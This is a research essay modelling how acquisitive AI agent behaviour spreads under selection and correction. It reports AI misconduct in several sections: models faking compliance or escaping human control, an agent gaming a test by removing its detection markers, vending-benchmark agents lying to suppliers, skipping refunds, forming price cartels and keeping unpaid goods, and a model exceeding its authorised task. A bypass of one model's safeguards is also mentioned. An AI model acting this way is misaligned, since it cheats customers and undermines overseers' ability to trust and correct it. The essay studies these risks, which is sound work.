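This is a version of mutation–selection balance, a theory that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane developed about a century ago to explain why harmful genetic variants persist. *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects* explains that the variants stop changing in frequency when mutation creates them as fast as selection removes them. It also notes that sequencing of hundreds of thousands of healthy people fits the theory, since variants that disrupt important genes are much rarer than they would be without selection. *Gametic selection favours polyandry and selfing* gives the stable frequency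 as the arrival rate divided by the rate at which selection removes the variant when it is rare. This formula requires mutation to be very rare and selection to be weak. For the purchasing agents, the removal rate of a rare variant is *c* − *s*, because the variant's commercial advantage offsets part of the correction.

Such a balance can be used to estimate the arrival rate, as a study of the gene *BRCA1* shows. Inherited mutations in this gene raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics* assumes that about one woman in a thousand is a carrier and estimates from Quebec data that selection against the mutations is about 5.4% per generation. For new mutations to replace those lost to selection, they must arise in about five of every 100,000 people born. If hoarding stayed at 2% of a vendor's agent copies,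 and the vendor knew the removal rate and the variant's advantage, it could calculate how often hoarding arises anew in the same way.

In the purchasing case, the vendor could halve the steady share by halving arrivals, for example with a better release gate, or by raising removal from 10% to 15% a day. If removal slowed to 6% a day, the steady share would rise to about 10%. At 5% or below, there would be no balance and the hoarding variant would take over. If removal stopped, the variant would go from 2% of copies to half in about nine weeks.

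The balance also depends on whether people can notice a single case. The paper on recessive disease genes explains that some variants do harm only in people who inherit two copies. Such people are rare, so selection seldom acts on these variants, and the theory predicts that the variants become much more common. Hoarding might likewise go unnoticed until two hoarding agents claim the same budget. If the daily removal rate were then 10% times the variant's share, correction would be very weak while the variant was rare. With the same advantage and arrival rate as before, the share would settle at about 52% instead of 2%.

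### Selection, learning and search

In all of these calculations, each copy's behaviour is fixed. In their paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao call this case Darwinian, and they call the case where learning is inherited Lamarckian. They add a third case, agent-directed adaptation, in which members of a lineage learn and also generate several modified versions of themselves, and an evaluator keeps the best one for further learning.

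In the model, each member of a lineage chooses between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everyone who takes it, and members who take the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members always take the action more likely to succeed dies out the first time the other one succeeds. In the fastest-growing lineage, the share of members taking each action matches how often it succeeds, so 60% take an action that succeeds 60% of the time.

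Lo and Zhao measure how far a population falls short of this by its growth regret, the expected logarithmic growth it loses in each generation compared with the best possible behaviour. If an action pays off with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the members take it, the regret is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when *f* equals *p*. Near that point, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

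Lo and Zhao then change the odds from 40% to 60%, with only one member in ten thousand already behaving in the new best way. In their simulations, Darwinian adaptation takes about 145 generations to reduce regret to 1% of its initial value. Lamarckian adaptation takes 22 if learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation. Agent-directed adaptation takes 6.2 with one modified version per generation and 3.9 with ten. The selection equation predicts a similar Darwinian figure of about 141 generations, based on the better-adapted lineage's advantage of about 8.1% per generation.

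Learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes a large enough part of the gap in each generation, here at least 7.8%. Adding search to learning always increases the long-run rate, but each further version adds less, and on hard problems the total gain has a ceiling. Lo and Zhao also assume that every modified version moves in the right direction and that versions differ only in how far they move. They measure speed in generations rather than time. If a system has to test its versions one after another, each additional version lengthens the generation, so beyond some point more search slows adaptation.

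An estimate of *s* from customers switching products could therefore badly understate how fast a behaviour spreads among agents that learn from their own records. Vendors can also use this faster route to correct a behaviour, by retraining every copy instead of waiting for better products to displace bad ones. Whether the behaviour spreads faster than it can be removed then depends on who updates the copies more often and what those updates teach.

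### More search towards a wrong target

In Lo and Zhao's last theorem, agents whose evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour approach that behaviour exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one. Generating more versions speeds this up but doesn't reduce the error, so test scores keep improving while the agents' real performance stops short of the best possible.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own coding agents. One agent earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, which means claiming to have run tools that it had not run, by removing the markers the test used to detect the problem.

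In the model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage, because a lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster in the real environment. This can be very slow when the error is small. If the right figure is 60% and the evaluator's target is 55%, the better lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. If it started as one in ten thousand members of the population, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach a majority.

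For acquisitive behaviour, even this slow repair may not happen. The theorem assumes that the real environment rewards the right behaviour, but the market may reward hoarding. If a vendor's test doesn't check for idle budgets and customers like early deliveries, both the test and the market favour hoarding, and people have to correct it themselves.

### How long a learned rule lasts

Retraining an agent does not guarantee that it stays corrected. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. An agent that always completes the task does best in a sandbox, or test environment, that rewards only task completion, but its lineage dies out the first time its users reward following the rule. An agent that gives the two goals fixed weights breaks the rule more often as the task becomes more valuable,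 even where people never reward breaking it.

A third agent learns by counting how often each action was rewarded in a given situation, and it chooses between actions in roughly those proportions. Suppose people have taught a purchasing agent of this kind, over 1,000 cases, to give up its login after an order. If the vendor then trains it further in a sandbox that scores only fast delivery, the agent will keep its login at least half the time after about 1,000 sandbox cases. But someone who checked one decision per case would probably see a violation within the first 37 cases.

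The number of cases needed for a complete reversal grows in proportion to the amount of earlier training, while the number before a first violation grows only with the square root of that amount. A vendor that acts on the first violation therefore has much more time than one that waits for a trend. Violations also appear sooner in larger deployments. A vendor that checked a hundred copies at once would probably see one within about four cases per copy.

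An agent that forgets old experience is far easier to corrupt. In one example from Brennan and colleagues, each new case moves the agent a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, so seven sandbox cases are enough to reverse its behaviour, no matter how many times people taught it the rule.

When an agent counts all its cases equally, undoing sandbox training takes about as many cases as the training itself, so the advantage goes to whichever side can supply cases faster. If an automatic scorer ran 1,000 cases in an hour, a person who can judge 100 a day would need ten days to undo them. Brennan and colleagues also consider prohibitions built in from the start. Later training cannot erode these, but it also cannot correct them if they turn out to be wrong. Their experiments with small neural networks suggest that memory and the training target matter, but do not establish that the same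 mechanisms govern deployed language models.

### Penalties, apparent compliance and the end of control

In the coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao examine what happens when people penalise self-directed systems, for example by limiting their deployment. They compare four types of system. The first stays self-directed and accepts the penalties, while the second complies and spends resources serving people. The third stays self-directed but spends resources to look compliant, and the fourth spends resources to copy itself outside the channels that people control. Evaluations contain errors, so compliant systems are sometimes penalised too.

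In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, looking compliant by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one case in ten. Compliant systems then grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Self-directed systems outgrow them if the penalty is weaker, while a stronger penalty favours systems that merely look compliant, because the evaluators' mistakes do more harm to the honest ones. A vendor that doubled its penalties without improving its tests could therefore end up with fewer compliant agents.

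Even in the right range, selection may work slowly. With a penalty of 30%, compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones by about 18% per generation, but those that only look compliant by 2.7%. According to the selection equation, compliant systems that started at 1% would need about 26 generations to become as common as the self-directed type and about 172 to become as common as the look-alikes. Lo and Zhao's generations last three months to a year, so matching the look-alikes would take at least 43 years. Better evaluation would shorten this, because passing it would slow the look-alikes' growth more.

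Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when control ends. If people then help all systems equally, and serving people puts a system at a 5% disadvantage each generation, the ratio of fully human-serving systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its former value within fifty generations.

In other simulations, people continue to favour the systems that serve them. The average share of human-serving behaviour stays at 87% or more for the first human generation after control ends, but selection eventually lowers it to between 20% and 48%. The median time to approach those levels ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Good behaviour in the first decades after people relaxed control would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

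### Assumptions that may fail for AI agents

The selection equation holds *s* constant, but an advantage can depend on how common a variant is. *Temporal challenges in detecting balancing selection from population genomic data* simulates a mutation whose advantage equals 0.5 minus its current share. The mutation spreads quickly when rare, has no advantage at half of the population, and declines above that. Hoarding could follow the same pattern. The first company with a standing account might get priority from a supplier, but it would lose that priority if every customer had one. The advantage could instead grow as hoarding spreads if suppliers came to expect standing accounts and charged everyone else more. Correcting the behaviour early would then be much easier than correcting it late.

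The equation also counts only copies of each variant, but a behaviour can pass from one product to another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users of AI assistants who compare themselves with randomly chosen peers and copy their strategies. The larger the difference in success, the more likely the less successful user is to copy. If rival vendors imitated the accumulating agent in this way, the arrival rate would rise with the agent's share. If imitation added 3% of that share each day, the steady level in the earlier example would rise from 2% to 5%. If it added 5% of the share each day, removal would no longer keep the behaviour rare.

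None of the models includes deliberate strategy. Lo and Zhao note that more capable systems might anticipate selection pressures, change their behaviour deliberately, or influence the institutions that evaluate them. An agent that returned its idle budgets just before each review and rebuilt them afterwards would have a removal share near zero, even if the review caught every agent that was hoarding at the time. Lo and Zhao also leave out the organisations that develop and deploy AI systems, whose decisions may change the advantage, the interval and the removal share at the same time.

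The largest gap is in the data. Lo and Zhao say their parameters are hard to estimate and that readers should treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Biologists often lack the necessary figures even in controlled experiments. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* examined nine articles that measured fitness in continuous time. Six gave only the ratio of two growth rates, so a reader could not recover the selection advantage.

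For example, if one agent is reported to grow 1.3 times as fast as another, that could mean 1.3% a day against 1%, or 13% against 10%. The faster agent would take more than four years to go from 1% of copies to half in the first case, and about five months in the second. An experiment that reported only how much more money an acquisitive agent earned would be even less informative, because predicting its spread would also require knowing how many extra copies the money led to.

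## Experiments on whether acquisitive behaviour gives AI agents an advantage

Models of how acquisitive behaviour spreads assume that it has a selection advantage and calculate what follows, so they cannot show whether it has one. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets and in small populations of language models, but each experiment covers only part of the process.

Acquisitive behaviour compounds only if it improves an agent's results, better results lead to more copies or wider use of the agent, and the new copies keep the behaviour. In the purchasing case, keeping old logins must get the laptops delivered sooner, early delivery must persuade other companies to install the agent, and the agent they install must keep its logins too. Each of these steps can fail separately. Companies might choose purchasing software by price and never hear about delivery times, or the vendor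 might win customers with early deliveries and then move them to a new version that closes its accounts.

A variant that does better work can still decline if a small share of its new copies lose the habit that gives it an advantage. Suppose early deliveries give the accumulating variant 2% more new copies per generation than its rival, but a customer's settings override the accumulating habit in one new copy in ten. If each generation replaces the last, the accumulating variant shrinks by about 8% per generation relative to its rival while it is rare.

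Payoff is the easiest link to measure, because a simulated market produces a score at the end of every run.

### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A third model, GPT-4o mini, simulated twenty people with different biographies. Each read two competing messages, commented on both and chose one.

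El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred and trains the model to write more like it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on products, candidates and articles that were not in the training data, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

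The table gives the results for text feedback, which led to more wins on average. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself, so a gain of 5.9 points means the trained version won 55.9%.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won | Messages with false claims, before and after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% to 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14% |
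| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% to 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% to 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% to 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% to 5.53% | −29% |

The abstract's two figures for the sales task come from different training methods, so they don't measure a single trade-off. The 6.3% increase in sales came from rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

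False claims became more common even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, the trained model described a watch cover as soft silicone although the product listing did not mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

The gains also appeared with human participants. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

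Training for success therefore made most of these models less truthful, but it is much less clear that the false claims caused the success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold better. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. GPT-4o found misrepresentations in only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's sales pitches. Even if every one of those pitches had won a contest it would otherwise have lost, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. Livelier writing may explain most of the improvement, with exaggeration as a side effect.

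If so, a developer could remove the false claims without giving up many sales. El and Zou do not test this. They could have trained a model on the preferred messages after removing the false ones, then compared its win rate with the unfiltered model's.

Deception is also only a proxy for acquisitive behaviour. A sales model that invents a silicone cover gains a customer, but it collects no money, access or computing power for itself. The purchasing agent that hoards budgets may never lie. The two behaviours can occur together, because an agent that tries to keep more than its task requires may have to hide it, but we can learn little about the extent of one by measuring the other.

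A win rate also doesn't determine a selection advantage unless we specify how wins lead to copies. Suppose sellers compete in pairs for one customer at a time, and every losing seller adopts the winner's model. With Llama's gain of 5.9 points, the ratio of trained to untrained sellers would grow by about 12% per round, and the trained version would go from 1% of sellers to half in about 40 rounds. If only one losing seller in fifty switched, this would take about 1,900 rounds. El and Zou measured the win rate and had no reason to measure how often losing sellers switch models, so their results are consistent with both cases.

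The models made the false claims in messages about new products and candidates, so the tendency was in the weights and every copy would inherit it. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it does not show whether the tendency would grow, level off or fade if a developer repeated the process on each successor.

### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a longer-running test in which a language model operates a simulated vending machine. It tests whether the model can stay coherent over a long series of simple tasks, and performance often deteriorated. Backlund and Petersson also pointed out that running the machine involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that people could put to harmful use.

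Petersson heads Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that released a second version of the test. A model starts with $500 and runs the business for one simulated year, finding suppliers, haggling over prices, keeping the machine stocked and answering customers' complaints. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the new version added adversarial suppliers. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Only the final bank balance counts, and the model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise it.

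Acquisitive conduct here would be an agent taking goods without paying for them, or gaining control over its competitors' supplies or prices. A large balance is not in itself acquisitive, since earning money is the assigned task. Acquisitive conduct is possible in the Arena, a version in which several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

Scores on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* have risen quickly. Futurism reported that in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515.

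Some of Opus 4.6's earnings came from dishonesty. The website Claude World reports that the model told one supplier it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had ordered from competitors, but the claim got it a 40% discount. It also invented rival quotes, and in its review of the year it listed not paying refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it recruited its three competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

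These details come closer to measuring payoff than the final balances do, because they link an act to an amount of money. Some of the amounts appear modest. If unpaid refunds saved $400 in a year that ended with $8,000 in the bank, they contributed 5% of the total. A 40% discount could matter more, but only if the agent got it on a large share of its purchases.

### Earnings of honest and dishonest agents

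In May 2026, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost none of this conduct and earned much less than its predecessor. The subtitle of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Better Alignment, Worse Performance*, suggests that honesty reduced the model's earnings.

Opus 4.8 had several problems that were unrelated to honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It priced drinks well above its competitors' and refused to lower them after sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. When Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning the model did, its earnings rose considerably, probably because it ran out of working memory less often. Honesty may have hurt it only in haggling, where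 Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Invented quotes could explain part of that gap.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the best example of a more honest agent doing well. It earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although it quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who had received a faulty item. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. GPT-5.5 did join some price cartels, but lying to suppliers and cheating customers were evidently not necessary to win.

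In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. It also made the plan that comes closest to acquisitive behaviour, which was to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

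Two later contests had closer finishes or more widespread misconduct. TechFeed gives the balances for the July contest, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the number of broken truces. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the September results.

| Arena contest | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5 behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing; Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals and GPT-5.5 none |
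| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two, Kimi K3 one |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | No collusion, but all three deceived suppliers |

Misconduct was common among both high and low earners. In July, the model that broke the most promises came a close second. It paid out only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. In September, the clear winner kept goods it had not paid for, which is plainly acquisitive. But Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments, and both finished more than $2,000 behind the winner.

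The rankings cannot show how much money misconduct itself earns, because every comparison is between different models, which also differ in how well they plan, haggle and remember. The averages are also noisy. When each ran the business alone, Opus 5 made $11,182 and Opus 4.7 made $10,937, a gap of $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of more than $1,000 on each figure.

*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending benchmark, also criticises tests that report only a final outcome, because the outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded. It cites newer evaluations that attribute gains and losses to particular actions. Such an evaluation could show how much of GPT-6 Sol's balance came from goods it had not paid for. A simpler test would run the same model under two sets of instructions, only one of which forbids lying and keeping unpaid goods. The difference in earnings would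 show how much the misconduct earned in that simulation.

### Penalties and cooperation

The payoff also depends on what happens to an agent that is caught. Suppose a lie about loyalty saves 40% on a $200 order, or $80, and the supplier finds out one time in ten and refuses the discount. The lie then gains $72 on average. If losing that supplier's trust costs more than $720, the agent would do better to tell the truth. A year-long simulation in which suppliers are easy to replace will tend to understate that cost, and a real supplier might also sue.

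Agents in the Arena can report one another for unfair behaviour, and some evidence suggests that the prospect of punishment influences what they do. Opus 4.8 turned down one proposal to raise prices because it was risky and "probably against the rules". In another run, it concluded that the rules did not forbid coordination, joined the cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Andon Labs inferred that Opus 4.8 had refused more out of fear of consequences than for ethical reasons. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons for similar refusals.

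If Andon Labs is right, a credible penalty would remove some of the advantage of misconduct without retraining, but the misconduct could return wherever an agent expected no penalty. This is hard to judge because the models were aware of the simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that knows its customers are real may act better, so the vending results could overstate misconduct in actual use. They could also understate it if the agent suspects its examiners are watching.

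Other simulations have produced more cooperative behaviour. El and Zou cite research on cultural evolution among language models, in which repeated interaction led to cooperation and shared social norms. Repetition gives an agent a reason to keep its word, because a partner can refuse to deal with it next time. But cooperation among agents is not always good for people. A price cartel is cooperative, and a stable one costs customers more than one whose members keep breaking their agreements. Judging whether a cooperative trait is safe to let spread therefore requires knowing who is cooperating and whom the cooperation harms.

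### Language models that copy themselves

The agents in the vending simulation do not reproduce. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied models that do, so he could observe selection directly. Most of his models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights.

Each model could produce a text that served as its genome. The text was a program that built a new model and trained it on that same text, so that the new model could produce it too. The parent wrote the text one character at a time with some randomness, and its mistakes were the mutations. A sealed software environment ran the programs but did not choose which mutations to make.

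Hintze started a population of 100 models with a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on its own training and one trillion on each offspring, so it could produce 24. Hintze drew the next generation of 100 at random from all the offspring, so a model that made more working copies tended to have more descendants.

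Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose to 92%. Two mutations explain the improvement. Each disabled two settings by chance; one mutation made the model slightly wider, and the other made it learn faster. The carrier of the first mutation left 12 exact copies, compared with two for the ancestor. Counting only exact copies, that is a sixfold advantage per generation, enough to go from 1% of a population to half in under three generations. The experiment measures selection advantage directly because its result is the number of copies.

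An earlier run shows why the definition of success matters. Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking that their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Counting installations of an AI agent could be similarly misleading if most customers deleted it after a day.

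Hintze did not test acquisitive behaviour, and his design did not allow it. Every model received the same budget, and none could use the network or read another's files. A model could have more descendants only by copying more accurately or using less of the budget for each copy. To test hoarding, an experimenter would have to let models draw on a common pool of computing power and let some take more than they needed to reproduce.

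The results are more informative about inheritance. In a separate lineage, Hintze added 100 facts to the genome and selected only for accurate, efficient copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines that held the facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions about them correctly. In another lineage, he selected for skill at a simple game of catching falling blocks, and the lineage played perfectly by step 107. Selection improved the rewarded skill but let the unrewarded facts decay. A rule against keeping old logins might decay in the same way if a lineage copied itself imperfectly and nobody checked that the rule was still there, but an unrewarded habit of hoarding would decay too.

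Companies usually copy an AI system by copying its weight file, which reproduces every habit exactly. Hintze also let the weights mutate, in 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others survived by disabling their own mutations, after which every child was identical to its parent. None came close to mastering the block game.

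Exact copies of an AI agent therefore inherit its hoarding habit, but they would become better at hoarding only through a change such as further training or edited instructions.

Hintze ran one test with a real language model, the small Qwen3-0.6B, training a child from scratch on its parent's output. After two days on a rented data-centre chip, most of the child's offspring genomes worked, but the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests. Producing a population of 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. Evolution by this route is therefore too slow and expensive at present to outpace human correction. A cheaper route could combine exact weight copies with further training, which Hintze discusses but did not test.

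### From a higher score to a larger share

Adoption has the least evidence. Researchers often assume it instead of testing it. The simulation of 512 users who copy more successful peers, for example, fixes in advance how readily success attracts imitators. In the vending experiment, a higher balance gives an agent no extra machines, customers or copies, and its owner could keep the profit.

Scores of this kind seem only loosely related to how widely a model is used. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5, although each newer model earned less on the vending benchmark than its predecessor. Developers and customers evidently also weigh other things, such as price, reliability and coding skill. A trait that raised vending profits by 10% could still lose share if the model that had it did worse on those other measures.

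The connection between payoff and adoption might be much tighter for agents that people choose mainly by how much money they make. If a company ran twenty trading or purchasing agents and gave the next month's budget to the most profitable ones, payoff and adoption would be nearly the same thing. An experimenter could copy this by letting half the agents hoard, reallocating copies every month according to profit, and counting the hoarding agents after a year. Adding a monthly inspection that removed some of the hoarding agents would let the experiment include both correction and competition.

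## How quickly developers and customers replace or withdraw models

The vending experiments did not test whether a better score brings a model more users. In the commercial market, developers replace their models every few months and customers can change suppliers, so records of releases, withdrawals and sales give some idea of how fast correction and selection happen. These records cover whole models and companies, not single traits, and most of the dates come from the companies.

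### How long a model stays in front

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each language model. GPT-4 led it for about a year, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by mid-2026 the leading model had changed 17 more times. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

Models held the lead for very different lengths of time. In Epoch AI's table of release dates, OpenAI's o1 appeared on 17 December 2024 and led for 104 days before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher. OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 16 days later. The differences in score between successive leaders are small. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or just under two points every seven weeks. The 90% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost five points wide and overlaps with those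 of both o1 and o3, so some changes of leader may be measurement error.

Seven weeks is also the time between leaders from any company, so a single developer may take longer to replace its own model. But developers often change a model without renaming it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year, or about one every ten weeks. Each update involved new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

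Every release or update gives the developer a chance to correct unwanted behaviour. A correction that has to wait seven weeks for the next release must remove at least 39% of the unwanted copies if the unwanted variant has an advantage of 1% a day, and at least 91% if the advantage is 5% a day. These figures come from the earlier formula for correction in rounds.

A release can also spread unwanted behaviour. When a company changes the default model in a popular service, a previously rare trait can reach all of the service's users in a day or two, even if they would never have chosen it over the alternative.

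### Four withdrawals

The table gives four cases in which a developer withdrew a model, a version or a faulty change after release.

| Case | Release | First sign of trouble | Decision | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch; clear from early use by 27 April | 27–28 April | 29 April |
| Grok on X | Late on 7 July 2025 | Morning of 8 July | 8 July | 8 July, about 16 hours after the change |
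| Degraded Claude responses | 5 August 2025 (first bug) | Complaints in early August | Investigation in late August, fixes from 2 September | 18 September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Report of a way around its safeguards, by 12 June | 12 June | 12 June; access restored on 1 July |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that there was a clear problem.

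Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm but left the retrained weights in place. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were to get it later that day.

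The episode took about five days. The rollout and the rollback each took a day or two, because the company used the same machinery for both. The company spent most of the remaining time noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The delay was longer if counted from before launch, when testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a change to code outside the language model, which it said made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The code included an instruction to keep replies engaging. xAI disabled the bot on X about 16 hours after the change. The posts were public, so the company had little need for a monitoring system to discover the problem.

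The Claude case went much more slowly because the problem was hard to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and Anthropic could not tell the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

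On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic caused the bug to affect more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. Two other bugs had appeared on 25 and 26 August, with different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

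Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules protected users by limiting which conversations engineers could read, but this also made the bugs harder to reproduce.

Anthropic deployed the fix for the routing bug on 4 September, thirty days after the bug appeared. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud service by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September, so full correction took 44 days. Anthropic reported no ongoing issues in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, before the rollout was complete. Counting to that date would give a delay of 38 days.

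These engineering faults gave Claude no commercial advantage, and everyone at Anthropic had a reason to remove them, but doing so still took more than six weeks. An unwanted behavior that appeared in fewer than 1% of requests could take at least as long to find. If customers also liked it, there might be few complaints to prompt a search.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later because of a government order. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

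The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. People outside Anthropic feared what a user might do with the model, which had not acted towards any goal of its own.

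Anthropic disagreed with the recall, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new model releases. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If Anthropic is right, the suspension removed one product, but anyone who wanted the same ability could still get it from a rival.

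The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

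A developer that controls access to every copy of a model can thus remove it within hours of deciding to. The developers of all four products had this control because the products ran as online services. Companies tend to explain problems that many people have noticed, so published cases probably make correction look faster than it usually is. None of the four cases involved acquisitive behaviour, and people would probably take longer to notice an agent that quietly keeps old logins than they took to notice Grok's behaviour.

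### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release gate

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor when OpenAI tested it. The model did not always disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

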